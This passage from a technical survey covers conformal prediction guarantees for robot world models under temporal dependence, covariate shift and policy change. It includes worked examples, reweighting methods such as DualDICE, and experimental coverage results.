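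The periodic arm is similar. If n+1+τ is a multiple of the period K, the jump from the end of the record back to its beginning skips as much of the cycle as the deleted stretch does, so A and B have the same distribution and the switch coefficient is zero. Some τ below K satisfies this condition, so coverage is at least 1 − α − (K−1)/(n+1). A record of many cycles brings this bound close to 1 − α, even though β(τ) stays close to 1.

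The switch coefficient also fails when the dynamics are nearly free of noise. Zhai and colleagues study the recursion Yₜ = (Yₜ₋₁ + εₜ)/2, where εₜ is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1. Each flip's influence halves at every step, so the process has a very short memory in the everyday sense. But the binary digits of the current value contain all earlier flips, and the scores |Yₜ − ½| also determine earlier scores exactly, so neither β(τ) nor the switch coefficients become small. In a simulation with a squared version of this process, coverage was still 88.8% with 32 calibration points and 90.2% with 4,096.

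Zhai and colleagues replace mixing with a direct measure of influence. They change one random input and ask how likely this is to push a score k steps later across a threshold. If θ_k is the square root of that probability for the worst threshold, and Θ is the sum of θ_k over all k, then coverage differs from 1−α by at most

2/n + 3(Θ²/(4n))^(1/3),

provided that n is large enough. This can handle simulators with discrete random inputs, but the cube root makes it weak. For the coin-flip recursion, their estimate of Θ is about 4.4. With α = 0.1, the theorem then applies only from about 39,000 calibration points, and at 40,000 it guarantees 75%. A fully deterministic simulator, where only the initial state is random, gets no help from this measure, since there are no later inputs to change.

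### Transients, new policies and the assumption of stationarity

Data from a robot that starts from rest are not stationary until the robot has settled into its usual motion. The general inequality of Barber and Pananjady still holds, but the switch coefficients stay large because sequence A begins with the start-up phase and sequence B usually does not. Oliveira and colleagues have a version of their theorem for this case that subtracts a further term δ(j), the total variation distance between the distribution of test transition j and that of a randomly chosen calibration transition.

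Suppose that the first 200 of 1,000 calibration steps belong to the transient. Then δ(j) can be as large as 0.2 once the robot has settled, which lowers the guarantee by up to 20 percentage points. Discarding those 200 steps instead lowers the guarantee only from 84.0% to 82.7% in the example with β(τ) = 0.9^τ. However, the engineer needs to know when the transient ends, and calibrating on settled data gives no guarantee for the start-up phase of the next run.

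A change of policy is worse because a longer record does not help. If the calibration data come from a cautious controller and the test step from an aggressive one, adding more steps from the cautious controller does not change δ(j). A controller that keeps learning during the run may never reach a stationary state. Fixed weights that give recent data more influence can reduce the term when the drift is slow.

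The mixing rate also depends on the policy. A controller that corrects deviations quickly makes the system behave like the simulated series with a small λ, while one that corrects them slowly moves λ towards 1. An engineer who measured β(τ) under one controller therefore cannot assume it holds under another, even on the same robot.

### What an estimate of β(τ) can support

Engineers rarely know β(τ), and statisticians have mostly assumed it. McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2011), in *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms*, remark that mixing assumptions "are never tested" and propose the first estimator that works from a single record. They approximate the process by one with a finite memory and compare histograms of the past and future with what independence would give. Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, prove that the sum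 of the coefficients can be estimated consistently for any stationary ergodic process, roughly one whose long-run averages settle to the same values in every run. But consistency only guarantees that the estimate converges as the record grows indefinitely. There is no general rate of convergence for such a broad class, so we cannot certify from a finite record that β(51) is small.

Error rates require stronger assumptions. Grünewälder and Khaleghi (2024), in *Estimating the Mixing Coefficients of Geometrically Ergodic Markov Processes*, derive them for stationary Markov chains that mix exponentially fast and whose states are single real numbers or come from a finite set. They also doubt the rates McDonald and colleagues later published, which do not worsen as the state's dimension grows. Even density estimation from independent data gets harder in higher dimensions, and a robot's state usually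 has many dimensions.

For a finite set of states, the bound on the estimation error scales as log(n)/√n times the square of the number of states and the time over which dependence fades. At n = 1,000, log(n)/√n alone is about 0.22, while the coefficient in the worked example, 0.9^51, is 0.005. Ignoring the other two factors, the bound would reach that size only after more than ten million steps. The method also needs bounds on the mixing constants in advance, and these could be used directly in the coverage theorem.

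A plug-in estimate is therefore not a certificate, but it can still help an engineer decide how long to record, or show that dependence lasts too long for the available data. For these purposes it makes sense to study the scores alone, because a score is a single number even when the state is an image, and the scores' switch coefficients are never larger than those of the full data when the predictor has no memory. Fading autocorrelation of the scores is weaker evidence that dependence is fading, since uncorrelated scores can still be dependent.

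Coverage can also be checked directly on later data, but the test must allow for dependence. Zhai and colleagues estimate the variability of the covered fraction from blocks of the calibration record. In simulations of two standard models of fluctuating volatility, a 5% test that treated the data as exchangeable raised false alarms in 16% and 32% of runs. With the block-based estimate, the rates were 5.5% and 5.6% on very long records. On records of 512 steps they were 10.5% and 12.9%, which a correction for the small number of blocks reduced to 4.8% and 6.2%. The test can detect a failure of coverage, but it still assumes stationarity.

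### Methods built for time series

Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu proposed adapting the conformal procedure to time series by rearranging whole blocks of the series and comparing the score of the original order with the scores of the rearranged versions. Blocks keep most of the short-range dependence intact, so they are closer to exchangeable than single steps. The approximate guarantee holds under a weaker form of mixing than beta-mixing, but Oliveira and colleagues point out that the user has to choose a block structure, which affects both the guarantee and the computing time. For dependent data, the score function learned in training must also approach an ideal one as data accumulate.

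EnbPI, by Xu and Xie, trains an ensemble of models on resampled versions of the training data and builds intervals from the ensemble's errors. Its guarantee likewise assumes that the errors are mixing and that the model converges to the true regression function, which is a strong assumption for a world model.

Oliveira and colleagues compared EnbPI with split conformal prediction on the random walk around a ring, using a random forest and a 90% target. Split conformal prediction covered 91.4% of the test points with an average interval length of 0.34. EnbPI covered 86.6% with an average length of 0.15, and its coverage fell well below the target for long stretches. Fifteen more random sequences led to the same conclusion. One kind of process and one model are not enough to rank the methods in general, and EnbPI's shorter intervals could be useful where the model is accurate. But for a stationary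 run with a model of unknown quality, split conformal prediction needs fewer assumptions for its coverage guarantee.

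## Covariate shift: reweighting the calibration data

If a change of policy leaves the transition mechanism unchanged, the old calibration data still show what happens at each input, but the inputs appear in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani and colleagues correct for this with weighted conformal prediction, which gives some calibration scores more weight than others.

Under covariate shift, the n calibration transitions are drawn independently from a distribution P with input density p(x). The test transition is drawn independently from a distribution Q with input density q(x) and the same conditional distribution of y given x. Each input x is weighted by the likelihood ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x). It is enough to know w up to a constant factor, because only relative weights matter.

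Consecutive steps of a single run are not independent, so the weights correct for the covariate shift but not for the dependence over time. Sampling one transition at random from each episode would satisfy the independence requirement.

Sometimes an engineer knows the weights. Suppose a car collected 20% of its data on ice and its new route is 80% ice. If driving on each surface is otherwise the same as before, the weight is 4 on ice and 0.25 on asphalt. These weights are correct even if x also contains a camera image. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if only one variable changes its distribution, and the other inputs depend on it as before, the ratio for that variable is the ratio for the whole input. Usually the engineer has to estimate the ratio, but the theorem assumes it is known.

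### The chance that each point is the test point

Under covariate shift, the ranks of the test score are no longer equally likely, but they have computable probabilities. Imagine seeing all n+1 transitions z₁, …, zₙ₊₁ as an unordered set, without knowing which one is the test transition. If it is zᵢ, then zᵢ came from Q and the rest from P, so the density of the data is

q(zᵢ) × ∏_{j≠i} p(zⱼ) = w(xᵢ) × ∏_j p(zⱼ).

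The outcome drops out of the ratio q(zᵢ)/p(zᵢ) because its conditional distribution is the same under P and Q. The product on the right is the same for every i, so

P(test point is zᵢ | unordered set) = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

With equal weights this probability is 1/(n+1), as before. Otherwise the test score is a draw from the n+1 scores with these unequal probabilities. Let t be the smallest score such that the scores at or below t have a total probability of at least 1−α. For every unordered set of scores, the test score is at or below t with probability at least 1−α, so the same bound holds on average over the sets.

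Tibshirani and colleagues call the underlying property weighted exchangeability. Data have it if their joint density can be written as

w₁(z₁) × … × wₙ₊₁(zₙ₊₁) × g(z₁, …, zₙ₊₁),

where g does not depend on the order of its inputs. Ordinary exchangeability is the case in which every weight function equals 1. Under covariate shift only the last one differs from 1. The definition allows some kinds of dependence between the points, but computing the chances then generally requires a sum over all orderings of the data, which is impractical beyond very small samples.

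Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the same theorem for any change from P to Q with a known likelihood ratio, including a change in the mechanism. When the mechanism changes, the ratio depends on the outcome as well as the input, so an engineer would need to know how the new mechanism differs from the old one.

### Why the test point has its own weight at infinity

The test score is unknown when the planner needs the prediction set, so the procedure replaces it with infinity. This is harmless, because raising a score that already lies above a quantile does not move the quantile. The threshold for a new input x is therefore the smallest t for which

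(total weight of calibration scores ≤ t) ≥ (1−α) × (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x)).

If the calibration set has too little total weight, the threshold is infinite. Unlike in ordinary split conformal prediction, the threshold depends on w(x), so it can differ between inputs.

Leaving out the test point's weight breaks the guarantee even when there is no shift. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example with ten equally weighted calibration scores and a 90% target. Without the test point's weight, the threshold is the ninth smallest score, and coverage is 9/11, or 82%. Including the weight raises the threshold to the tenth smallest score and coverage to 10/11, or 91%.

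In a small example with unequal weights, the nine calibration scores are 1 to 9, and inputs with large errors are more common in deployment than in calibration. The test input has weight 2.

| Score | Weight | Cumulative weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.5 each | 3 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 9 | 2 | 9 |
| ∞ (test point) | 2 | 11 |

At α = 0.2, the cumulative weight has to reach 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, which happens at score 9. Without weights, the threshold would be 8. At α = 0.1, the cumulative weight has to reach 9.9, but the calibration weights add up to only 9. The threshold is therefore infinite, instead of 9 without weights, and the prediction set contains every possible next state.

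The set is infinite whenever the test point's share of the total weight exceeds α. Here the share is 2/11, or 18%. For a test input with weight 0.5, the share would be 5%, and the threshold at α = 0.1 would be 9. Whether the same calibration data give a usable margin can therefore depend on how familiar the test input is.

Li (2026), in *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, studies a randomised version of the rule with coverage of exactly 1−α at every calibration size. In the example at α = 0.1, it would return a threshold of 9 with probability 55% and infinity with probability 45%. A planner gains little from a randomised threshold, but Li also proves an optimality result. If the score is 1/f(y|x), where f is the true conditional density of the outcome, this rule has the smallest expected set size of all rules that are valid for every weighted exchangeable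 distribution. The best score does not depend on the shift. The smallest expected size can be infinite, and then every rule with the same guarantee has infinite expected size.

### The airfoil experiment

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on the wing-noise data mentioned earlier, which contain 1,503 measurements with five inputs, including sound frequency, angle of attack and air speed. In each of 5,000 trials, they randomly split the data into a quarter for fitting a linear regression, a quarter (about 375 points) for calibration and half for testing. To create a shifted test set with known true weights, they resampled the test points with probabilities proportional to exp(−x₁ + x₅), where x₁ is the log frequency and x₅ measures the thickness of a layer of air near the wing's surface.

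| Test data | Calibration, with a 90% target | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Not shifted | Unweighted | 90.2% |
| Shifted | Unweighted | 82.2% |
| Shifted | True weights | 90.8% |
| Shifted | Estimated weights | 91.0% |

The weights restored average coverage, but coverage varied more between trials than it did without a shift. The experiment confirms the theorem under favourable conditions. Resampling keeps the relationship between inputs and outcomes intact, and every shifted test point comes from the same pool as the calibration data. A real change of controller may alter that relationship or produce test points from outside that pool.

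Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022) found in *JAWS* that the jackknife+, which avoids setting aside calibration data by refitting the model with each data point left out in turn, also loses coverage on shifted airfoil data. Likelihood-ratio weights restore its guarantee too, although that guarantee is only 1−2α. Prinster and colleagues contrast these weights with fixed weights, such as those that favour recent data. Fixed weights can be used when the type of change is unknown, but they leave a gap in the coverage guarantee that likelihood-ratio weights avoid if the change is a covariate shift.

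A few observed outcomes from deployment make it possible to test the assumption that the mechanism is unchanged. If it is unchanged and the weights are correct, the weighted calibration scores and the deployment scores should have the same distribution. Pournaderi gives a test for a difference between the two that accounts for the extra noise from weighting. A large difference shows that at least one of the assumptions is wrong. Agreement does not prove that both are right, because the mechanism can change without changing the distribution of the scores.

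### Effective sample size

Weighting makes the threshold noisier because a few heavy points can determine it. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size,

n̂ = (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ))² / (w(x₁)² + … + w(xₙ)²).

The effective sample size n̂ equals n when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single point carries nearly all the weight. For the nine scores in the worked example, it is 9²/13.5 = 6. In the airfoil experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues also ran the unweighted method on unshifted data with only n̂ calibration points. Its coverage varied between trials about as much as the weighted method's, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

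For large n, n̂ is about n/(1+χ²), where 1+χ² is the average of w(x)² over the collection distribution and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of Q from P. This divergence grows quickly with the shift. If a robot's speed has a Gaussian distribution and a new controller raises the mean by one standard deviation, 1+χ² equals e, about 2.7, so n̂ is about 368 for 1,000 calibration points. A change of two standard deviations reduces n̂ to about 18, and a change of three reduces it to less than one. Small changes in many inputs reduce n̂ just as much. With ten independent Gaussian inputs, each shifted by one standard deviation, 1+χ² is e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

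The effective sample size does not depend on which scores receive the most weight. Pournaderi compares three shifts at a 90% coverage target, all with 1+χ² = 16/7. With 1,000 calibration points, his variances imply that coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points if the heavy weights fall on large scores, 1.4 if they are unrelated to the scores, and 1.1 if they fall on small scores. A more aggressive controller probably resembles the first case, since errors in the robot-arm data grew with the size of the movement.

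Weighting also adds noise when the shift is harmless. In the example of the differently painted room, unweighted calibration already has the right coverage, but weights based on the full camera image would reduce the effective sample size, perhaps to almost nothing. It therefore helps to base the weights only on inputs that affect the errors.

### Valid sets that are of little use

The theorem guarantees marginal coverage of at least 1−α however concentrated the weights are, because the threshold rises to infinity when the data are insufficient. An infinite set always contains the true outcome, so if a fraction ρ of deployment inputs receive one, all the misses fall on the rest, where the miss rate can be as high as α/(1−ρ). A planner that acts only when it has a finite margin can face this higher rate. In the Gaussian example with a shift of two standard deviations, 1,000 calibration points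 and α = 0.1, roughly 9% of inputs receive an infinite set, so the miss rate among the others could reach 11%. If half the inputs received one, it could reach 20%.

Concentrated weights also weaken calibration-conditional coverage. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, construct a case in which deployment often visits a small region that collection rarely reached, and in which errors happen to be small. Suppose that the region accounts for 0.01% of collection and 10% of deployment. Its weight is then about 1,000, compared with 0.9 elsewhere. With 1,000 calibration points and a 90% target, there are two likely outcomes:

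- About 90% of calibration sets contain no point from the region, and their coverage is about 91%.
- About 9% contain exactly one. That point has more than half of the calibration weight and a very small score, so it pulls the threshold down, and coverage is about 81%.

Coverage averages 90%, as the theorem guarantees, but an engineer with an unlucky calibration set has about twice the intended miss rate. The engineer cannot detect this from the effective sample size, which is 1,000 for calibration sets that miss the region because all their weights are equal, whereas the formula n/(1+χ²) gives about 10. Wang and Goel show that as the region shrinks, the calibration size needed for a calibration-conditional guarantee grows without limit, even when the weights are known.

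One very large weight need not reduce the effective sample size this much. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, considers a subgroup that makes up 0.05% of the calibration distribution and about 1% of deployment. Its weight is 21, so under a bound based on the largest weight, 1,000 calibration points would count as only 48. But 1+χ² is only 1.2. Pournaderi's bound replaces the largest weight with the average weight over the fraction α of deployment where the weights are highest, which is 5.2 here for α = 0.05. The subgroup has little influence because 1% of deployment is well within the allowed miss rate of 5%. For the same reason, the sets can miss every outcome in the subgroup and still satisfy the guarantee.

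For weights known to be at most 4, a simpler bound in the same paper gives 95% coverage with 95% confidence from about 1,100 calibration points, compared with about 275 without a shift. If χ² is infinite, coverage still converges to the target as n grows, but more slowly than the usual 1/√n rate. For some heavy-tailed weights, the error shrinks only like n^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data.

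Clipping the weights at a maximum B makes the threshold more stable but introduces a bias. Wang and Goel show that coverage falls by at most the average of max(w(x) − B, 0) over the collection distribution, and that raising the target coverage by this amount compensates for the loss. In one of their examples, inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 during collection and w(x) = 1/(2√x), so χ² is infinite. The bound is then 1/(4B). Clipping at 10 lowers coverage by at most 2.5 percentage points, so calibrating for 92.5% guarantees 90% on average. Clipping at 1 makes the correction equal to the total variation distance, the same correction the unweighted method would need.

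### Inputs that never occurred during collection

The theorem requires that any set of inputs with probability zero in collection also has probability zero in deployment, a condition called absolute continuity. Inputs that occur in collection but never in deployment are harmless, since their calibration points get weight zero. But if an arm moved at up to 1 metre per second during collection and the new controller moves it at 1.5, then at that speed p(x) = 0, the ratio is infinite, and there are no calibration points to reweight.

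No method can fill this gap without further assumptions. Two arms could behave identically up to 1 metre per second, with one starting to vibrate above that speed. If the calibration data only cover the lower speeds, their distribution is the same for both arms, so no procedure can tell the arms apart. A set valid for both must allow for the vibration, which could be of any size, so no finite set is safe in general.

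The usual weights still guarantee coverage of at least 1−α among inputs in the region that both policies visit, because restricting deployment to this overlap multiplies all its weights by the same constant, which cancels when the weights are normalized. Outside the overlap, the planner can use the infinite set or decline to act. Using finite sets there lowers the overall guarantee. If 5% of deployment inputs lie outside the overlap, a 90% guarantee inside it ensures only 0.95 × 90% = 85.5% overall. Calibrating for about 94.7% inside the overlap would restore 90%. If the fraction of inputs outside exceeds α, no calibration level inside the overlap can guarantee 1−α overall.

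The boundary of the overlap is rarely known, and a region with very little calibration data causes almost as much trouble as one with none. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) chooses the region from the data. Its optimiser selects bounded calibration weights and which test inputs to keep, so that the weighted calibration inputs match the kept test inputs as closely as possible. The user sets the minimum fraction to keep. The coverage guarantee is approximate and applies only to the kept inputs. The method was developed for predicting molecular properties, where rejecting one molecule does not affect the next, but a robot that steers away from rejected states changes its own state distribution and therefore the weights.

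Wang and Goel suggest, as future work, a similar split of the input space into one part with nearly exact coverage and another guaranteed to have little probability under the calibration distribution. For a robot, the second part would also need to be rare in deployment. Speeds above 1 metre per second have probability zero under the arm's calibration distribution, but the new controller could spend most of its time there. A finite margin at those speeds requires either new data or an assumption about how fast the model's errors can grow beyond the tested speeds.

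## Policy change as a covariate shift in states and actions

When an engineer replaces a robot's controller and leaves the hardware alone, the likelihood ratio splits into one part that the engineer may know and another that depends on the unknown dynamics. Let π₀(a|s) be the probability that the collection policy picks action a in state s, and π₁(a|s) the same for the deployment policy. Let d₀ and d₁ be their state occupancies, the distributions of states that they visit, and let K(y|s, a) be the transition mechanism. A transition then has density d₀(s) π₀(a|s) K(y|s, a) in collection and d₁(s) π₁(a|s) K(y|s, a) in deployment. If the mechanism is the same in both, K cancels, and the weight is

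w(s, a) = d₁(s)/d₀(s) × π₁(a|s)/π₀(a|s).

Mittal and Gupta state this factorisation for world models. The factorisation requires overlap in both states and actions. The action ratio is easy to compute if the engineer wrote both policies and the collection policy chose its actions with some randomness. A deterministic collection policy leaves no overlap in any state where the new policy acts differently. If people operated the robot, the engineer has to estimate the collection policy π₀.

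The state-occupancy ratio equals one when both policies encounter the same distribution of states. This happens at the first step of an episode, or when the old controller runs the system and the new one takes over for a single action. It also happens for a sorting robot if the next item on the belt does not depend on how the robot handled the last one.

In closed loop, earlier actions determine later states, so small differences between policies accumulate. Suppose a car's speed rises by one level whenever its controller accelerates and drops to zero whenever it brakes. The old controller accelerates with probability 0.5 and the new one with probability 0.6, so the action ratio never exceeds 1.2. In the long run, speed level k has probability 0.5 × 0.5^k under the old controller and 0.4 × 0.6^k under the new one. Level 10 is about 5 times as common as before, and level 20 about 31 times.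 This calculation uses the rule that links actions to speeds, which on a real robot is the transition mechanism that the world model only approximates. Simulating the new policy inside the world model would give an estimate of d₁, but the model's errors would then also affect the weights.

### The cost of weighting whole trajectories

Weighting entire episodes avoids the occupancy ratio. The density of an episode is the density of its initial state times a factor π(aₜ|sₜ) K(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ) for each step. If both policies start from the same distribution, everything cancels except the action probabilities, and the weight is

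w = ∏ₜ π₁(aₜ|sₜ)/π₀(aₜ|sₜ).

The difficulty is the variance of this product. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* that if the one-step ratios are independent and identically distributed, the average squared weight after T steps is (1+χ²)^T, where χ² is the one-step chi-squared divergence. For the two car controllers, the one-step ratio is 1.2 or 0.8 with equal probability during collection, so its average square is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. The effective sample size is therefore the number of episodes multiplied by 1.04^(−T).

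| Steps per episode | Effective fraction | Value of 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 962 |
| 50 | 14% | 141 |
| 200 | 0.04% | 0.4 |

A typical 200-step episode from the old controller has 100 accelerations and a weight of 0.017, compared with 120 accelerations and a weight of 56 for one from the new controller. A few unusual calibration episodes therefore carry nearly all the weight, even though the two controllers differ only slightly at each step. If the new policy were deterministic and the old one chose between two actions at random, only one in 10¹⁵ of the old policy's 50-step episodes would match the new policy's actions at every step.

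Gaps in overlap also grow with the horizon. If 1% of the new policy's actions never occurred during data collection, 87% of its 200-step episodes contain at least one action without calibration data. The other 13% still have well-defined weights, so Chen and colleagues go too far when they conclude from such a gap that the two distributions over episodes are mutually singular, meaning that they do not overlap. Their conclusion becomes true in the limit of an endless episode.

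Covering a single step requires only the weight w(s, a), which can be far less variable than the weight for a whole trajectory. In the car example, the long-run occupancy ratio has a mean square of 1.14, and multiplying by 1.04 for the action gives 1.19. The effective fraction is therefore 84%, however long the car has been driving. This does not help a tube around a whole trajectory, because its coverage depends on the joint distribution of all the steps.

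### Estimating the occupancy ratio with DualDICE

*DualDICE* (Nachum, Chow and colleagues, 2019) estimates the combined state and action ratio from logged transitions, without running the new policy. It uses a discounted occupancy, which is the distribution of the state and action at a random time that equals t with probability (1−γ)γ^t, for some γ below 1.

The starting point is that the desired ratio is the function x(s, a) that minimises

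½ E_old[x(s, a)²] − E_new[x(s, a)],

where the averages are over the logged data and the new policy's discounted occupancy. Nobody has samples for the second average. DualDICE therefore writes x(s, a) = ν(s, a) − γE[ν(s′, a′)], where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the new policy would choose there. In the average over the new policy's discounted occupancy, the subtracted term at each step cancels the leading term at the next. Only (1−γ) times the average of ν at the initial state and action remains, and this requires just the initial states and the new policy's action probabilities. An optimiser can then fit ν to the logged transitions and recover x. The method does not need π₀, so the data may come from several unknown policies, but it assumes that the true ratio is bounded.

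Nachum and colleagues tested the estimated ratios by using them to predict a new policy's average reward. On Taxi, a small task with a finite number of states, DualDICE performed about as well as an earlier method based on temporal differences. On the control tasks Cartpole and Reacher, with neural networks, its predictions were close to the true average reward in all cases, while the earlier method did poorly on Cartpole and learned nothing useful on Reacher.

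These results are encouraging, but they do not measure coverage. A ratio can give the right average reward and still be wrong in the states where the world model makes its largest errors. The theoretical guarantee also concerns the error in the reward, not in the weights. The discount changes what "coverage" means. With γ = 0.99, half of the probability falls on the first 69 steps, so coverage can be good on average but poor at step 500. *GenDICE* (2020) extends the approach to γ = 1, where DualDICE's change of variables fails. As Chen and colleagues point out, even a perfect stationary ratio is useful only for estimating long-run averages. It cannot give the probability that a robot hits a wall within a fixed time.

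### Conformal prediction for a policy nobody has run

Other researchers have combined conformal prediction with off-policy evaluation, which estimates how well a policy would do from data collected under another one. Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, treat the one-step case. Their prediction set comes before the new policy has picked its action, so the weight has to average over the possible actions:

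w(x, y) = ∫P(y|x, a) π₁(a|x) da / ∫P(y|x, a) π₀(a|x) da.

Here x is the state alone. Because the weight depends on the outcome, the procedure computes a separate threshold for each candidate y, for example on a grid of 100 values. It also needs an estimate of P(y|x, a). Giving the world model the action as input avoids both steps, because the one-step weight is then just the action ratio.

The following results are for the largest policy change in a simulation with four actions, 5,000 calibration points and a 90% target.

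| Method | Coverage | Mean interval length |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted conformal | 85% | 9.0 |
| Weighted conformal, true weights | 90% | 9.6 |
| Weighted conformal, estimated weights | 91% | 10.0 |
| Sampling from the fitted outcome model | 87% | 8.3 |
| Importance sampling, same interval for every x | 94% | 43.1 |

The estimated weights came from the same fitted outcome model that gave 87% coverage when used directly, so weighting was less sensitive to the model's errors. On a website-ranking dataset, the policy change made the unweighted sets too large instead of too small. Their coverage rose from 91% to 96% as the policies moved apart, while weighting kept coverage between 89% and 91%.

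If the new policy is deterministic, calibration can use only the logged points whose action matches the new policy's choice, weighted by the collection policy's probabilities. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) takes this approach. This discards a tolerable share of the data for one decision with a few options, but over many steps almost no episode matches the new policy's choice at every step.

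*Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extends the method to many steps and predicts the total reward of an episode from its initial state. Its weight is the trajectory ratio averaged over all episodes with the same initial state and total reward. This average varies less than the ratio itself. The same construction would work for the largest prediction error in an episode, which is the score used to build a trajectory tube.

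They tested it on a simulated warehouse with 11 possible order sizes. The collection policy picked a random order 40% of the time and the best one otherwise. The new policies picked randomly between 15% and 65% of the time. At either end of this range, raw trajectory ratios would have an effective fraction of about 1.8% over 20 steps and 0.03% over 40. With 20 steps, the standard conformal score kept coverage at the 90% target across the range, but its intervals became long because they stayed centred on the old policy's reward. Calibrating the lower and upper ends separately let the intervals shift and shortened them. With 40 steps, an importance-sampling baseline kept its coverage only when the two policies were almost the same, while the conformal methods did better.

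The warehouse has few states and rewards, so Foffano and colleagues could estimate each weight by averaging within a cell. They also considered training a function approximator on the ratios, but over long horizons most ratios are close to zero and a few are huge, so the approximator tends to output zero. For returns over an infinite horizon, *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) uses ratios over a limited number of steps. The weights are hard to estimate when there are many steps, and the coverage guarantee is only asymptotic.

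### What an error in the weights costs

Suppose an engineer estimates the weights as ŵ from data that played no part in the calibration. Dividing ŵ by its average over the collection distribution P turns it into an exact likelihood ratio, but for an implied target Q̂ instead of the real target Q. Weighted conformal prediction therefore covers at least 1−α of outcomes under Q̂. By the same argument as for a shift from P to Q, moving from Q̂ to Q lowers coverage by at most their total variation distance, so

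coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(Q, Q̂).

If ŵ averages to one, the penalty equals half the average of |w − ŵ| over P, the form used by Taufiq and colleagues. Setting ŵ = 1 makes Q̂ equal to P and recovers the bound for unweighted calibration. Estimated weights therefore improve the guarantee only if Q̂, the target they imply, is closer to the real target than P is. In the car example, ice makes up 20% of the data and 80% of the new route. Weights based on an estimate of 70% would give a penalty of at most 10 percentage points, compared with 60 without weights.

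A common way to estimate the ratio is to train a classifier to tell deployment inputs from collection inputs. If a fraction ρ of the training examples comes from deployment and the classifier gives input x a probability h(x) of being one of them, Bayes' rule yields

ŵ(x) = (1−ρ)/ρ × h(x)/(1−h(x)).

The classifier needs no outcomes from deployment, which is an advantage in medicine, where an outcome may take years. This matters less in robotics, because the states that a new policy visits are usually known only after someone has run it, and each next state in that run is also the outcome of the previous step. The engineer could use those outcomes to calibrate on the new policy directly. The classifier is still useful when the inputs are available in advance, for example when a new policy proposes actions in logged states. DualDICE avoids the need to run the new policy first because it needs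 only initial states.

Mittal and Gupta also bound the penalty by the classifier's regret Δ, the amount by which its expected log loss exceeds the best possible. If h stays between γ and 1−γ, where γ is now a clipping level, the average of |w − ŵ| is at most √(Δ/2)/(ργ). With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.05, this bound guarantees a coverage loss of at most ten percentage points only if the regret is at most 0.0000125. Certifying such a small regret with their simplest finite-sample bound would take hundreds of billions of examples, even when choosing between only two classifiers. The regret bound explains why a better classifier gives better coverage, but it is too loose to certify that coverage.

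High-dimensional inputs make the ratio harder to estimate, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) calls a major obstacle to using conformal methods under shift. In *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) learn a threshold function h(x) directly instead of estimating the whole ratio. They use the fact that the average of w(x)h(x) over the collection distribution equals the average of h(x) over the deployment distribution, which they can estimate from unlabelled inputs. Coverage is close to the target if the function class can represent the true ratio well enough.

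Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) prove in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* that, without exact prior knowledge of either the shift or the conditional distribution of outcomes, a prediction set with guaranteed finite-sample coverage must have infinite size with high probability. They therefore aim for coverage that approaches the target as the sample size grows.

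Their doubly robust method combines the weights with a model m̂(x, q) of the probability that the score at input x is at most q. It estimates coverage at threshold q by averaging m̂ over deployment inputs, then adds a correction, the weighted average error of m̂ on the calibration data. If m is the true probability, the remaining error is

E_P[(ŵ − w)(m − m̂)].

This is zero if either estimate is exact. If both have a root-mean-square error of 0.1, it is at most 0.01, or one percentage point of coverage. The approach suits world models because m depends on the state and action but not on the policy, so we can fit it to the old data. However, both estimates tend to be worst in states that the old policy rarely visited, where the product of their errors may not be small.

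### A frozen world model on a Franka arm

Mittal and Gupta also tested estimated weights in their robot-arm experiment, where unweighted coverage fell to 55.0%. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts the features that the vision network DINOv2 would extract from the next camera frame, given two earlier frames and the arm's movements. The score is the root-mean-square error of the predicted features.

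The experimenters ranked the 192 transitions by the size of the movement and scaled the ranks g to run from −1 to 1. They drew calibration transitions with probability proportional to e^(−λg) and test transitions with probability proportional to e^(λg), so the true weight is proportional to e^(2λg). At the strongest shift, λ = 1.5, this weight ranges from 0.05 to 20. They learned the weights with a logistic regression on g, trained on separate draws. Each of 50 repetitions used 500 calibration draws and 10,000 test draws. The table shows coverage for a 90% target and the effective sample size with learned weights.

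| λ | Unweighted | True weights | Learned weights | Learned, clipped at 5 | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.5 | 81.6% | 90.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 1 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% | 175 |
| 1.5 | 55.0% | 91.0% | 90.9% | 83.8% | 73 |

Learned weights restored the target coverage at every shift. At the strongest shift, they raised the average threshold by 36%, from 0.944 to 1.281, and no prediction set was infinite. The target distribution implied by the weights was within 0.9 percentage points of the real one in total variation, which guarantees at least 89.1% coverage. The bound based on the classifier's regret guarantees only 66.5%.

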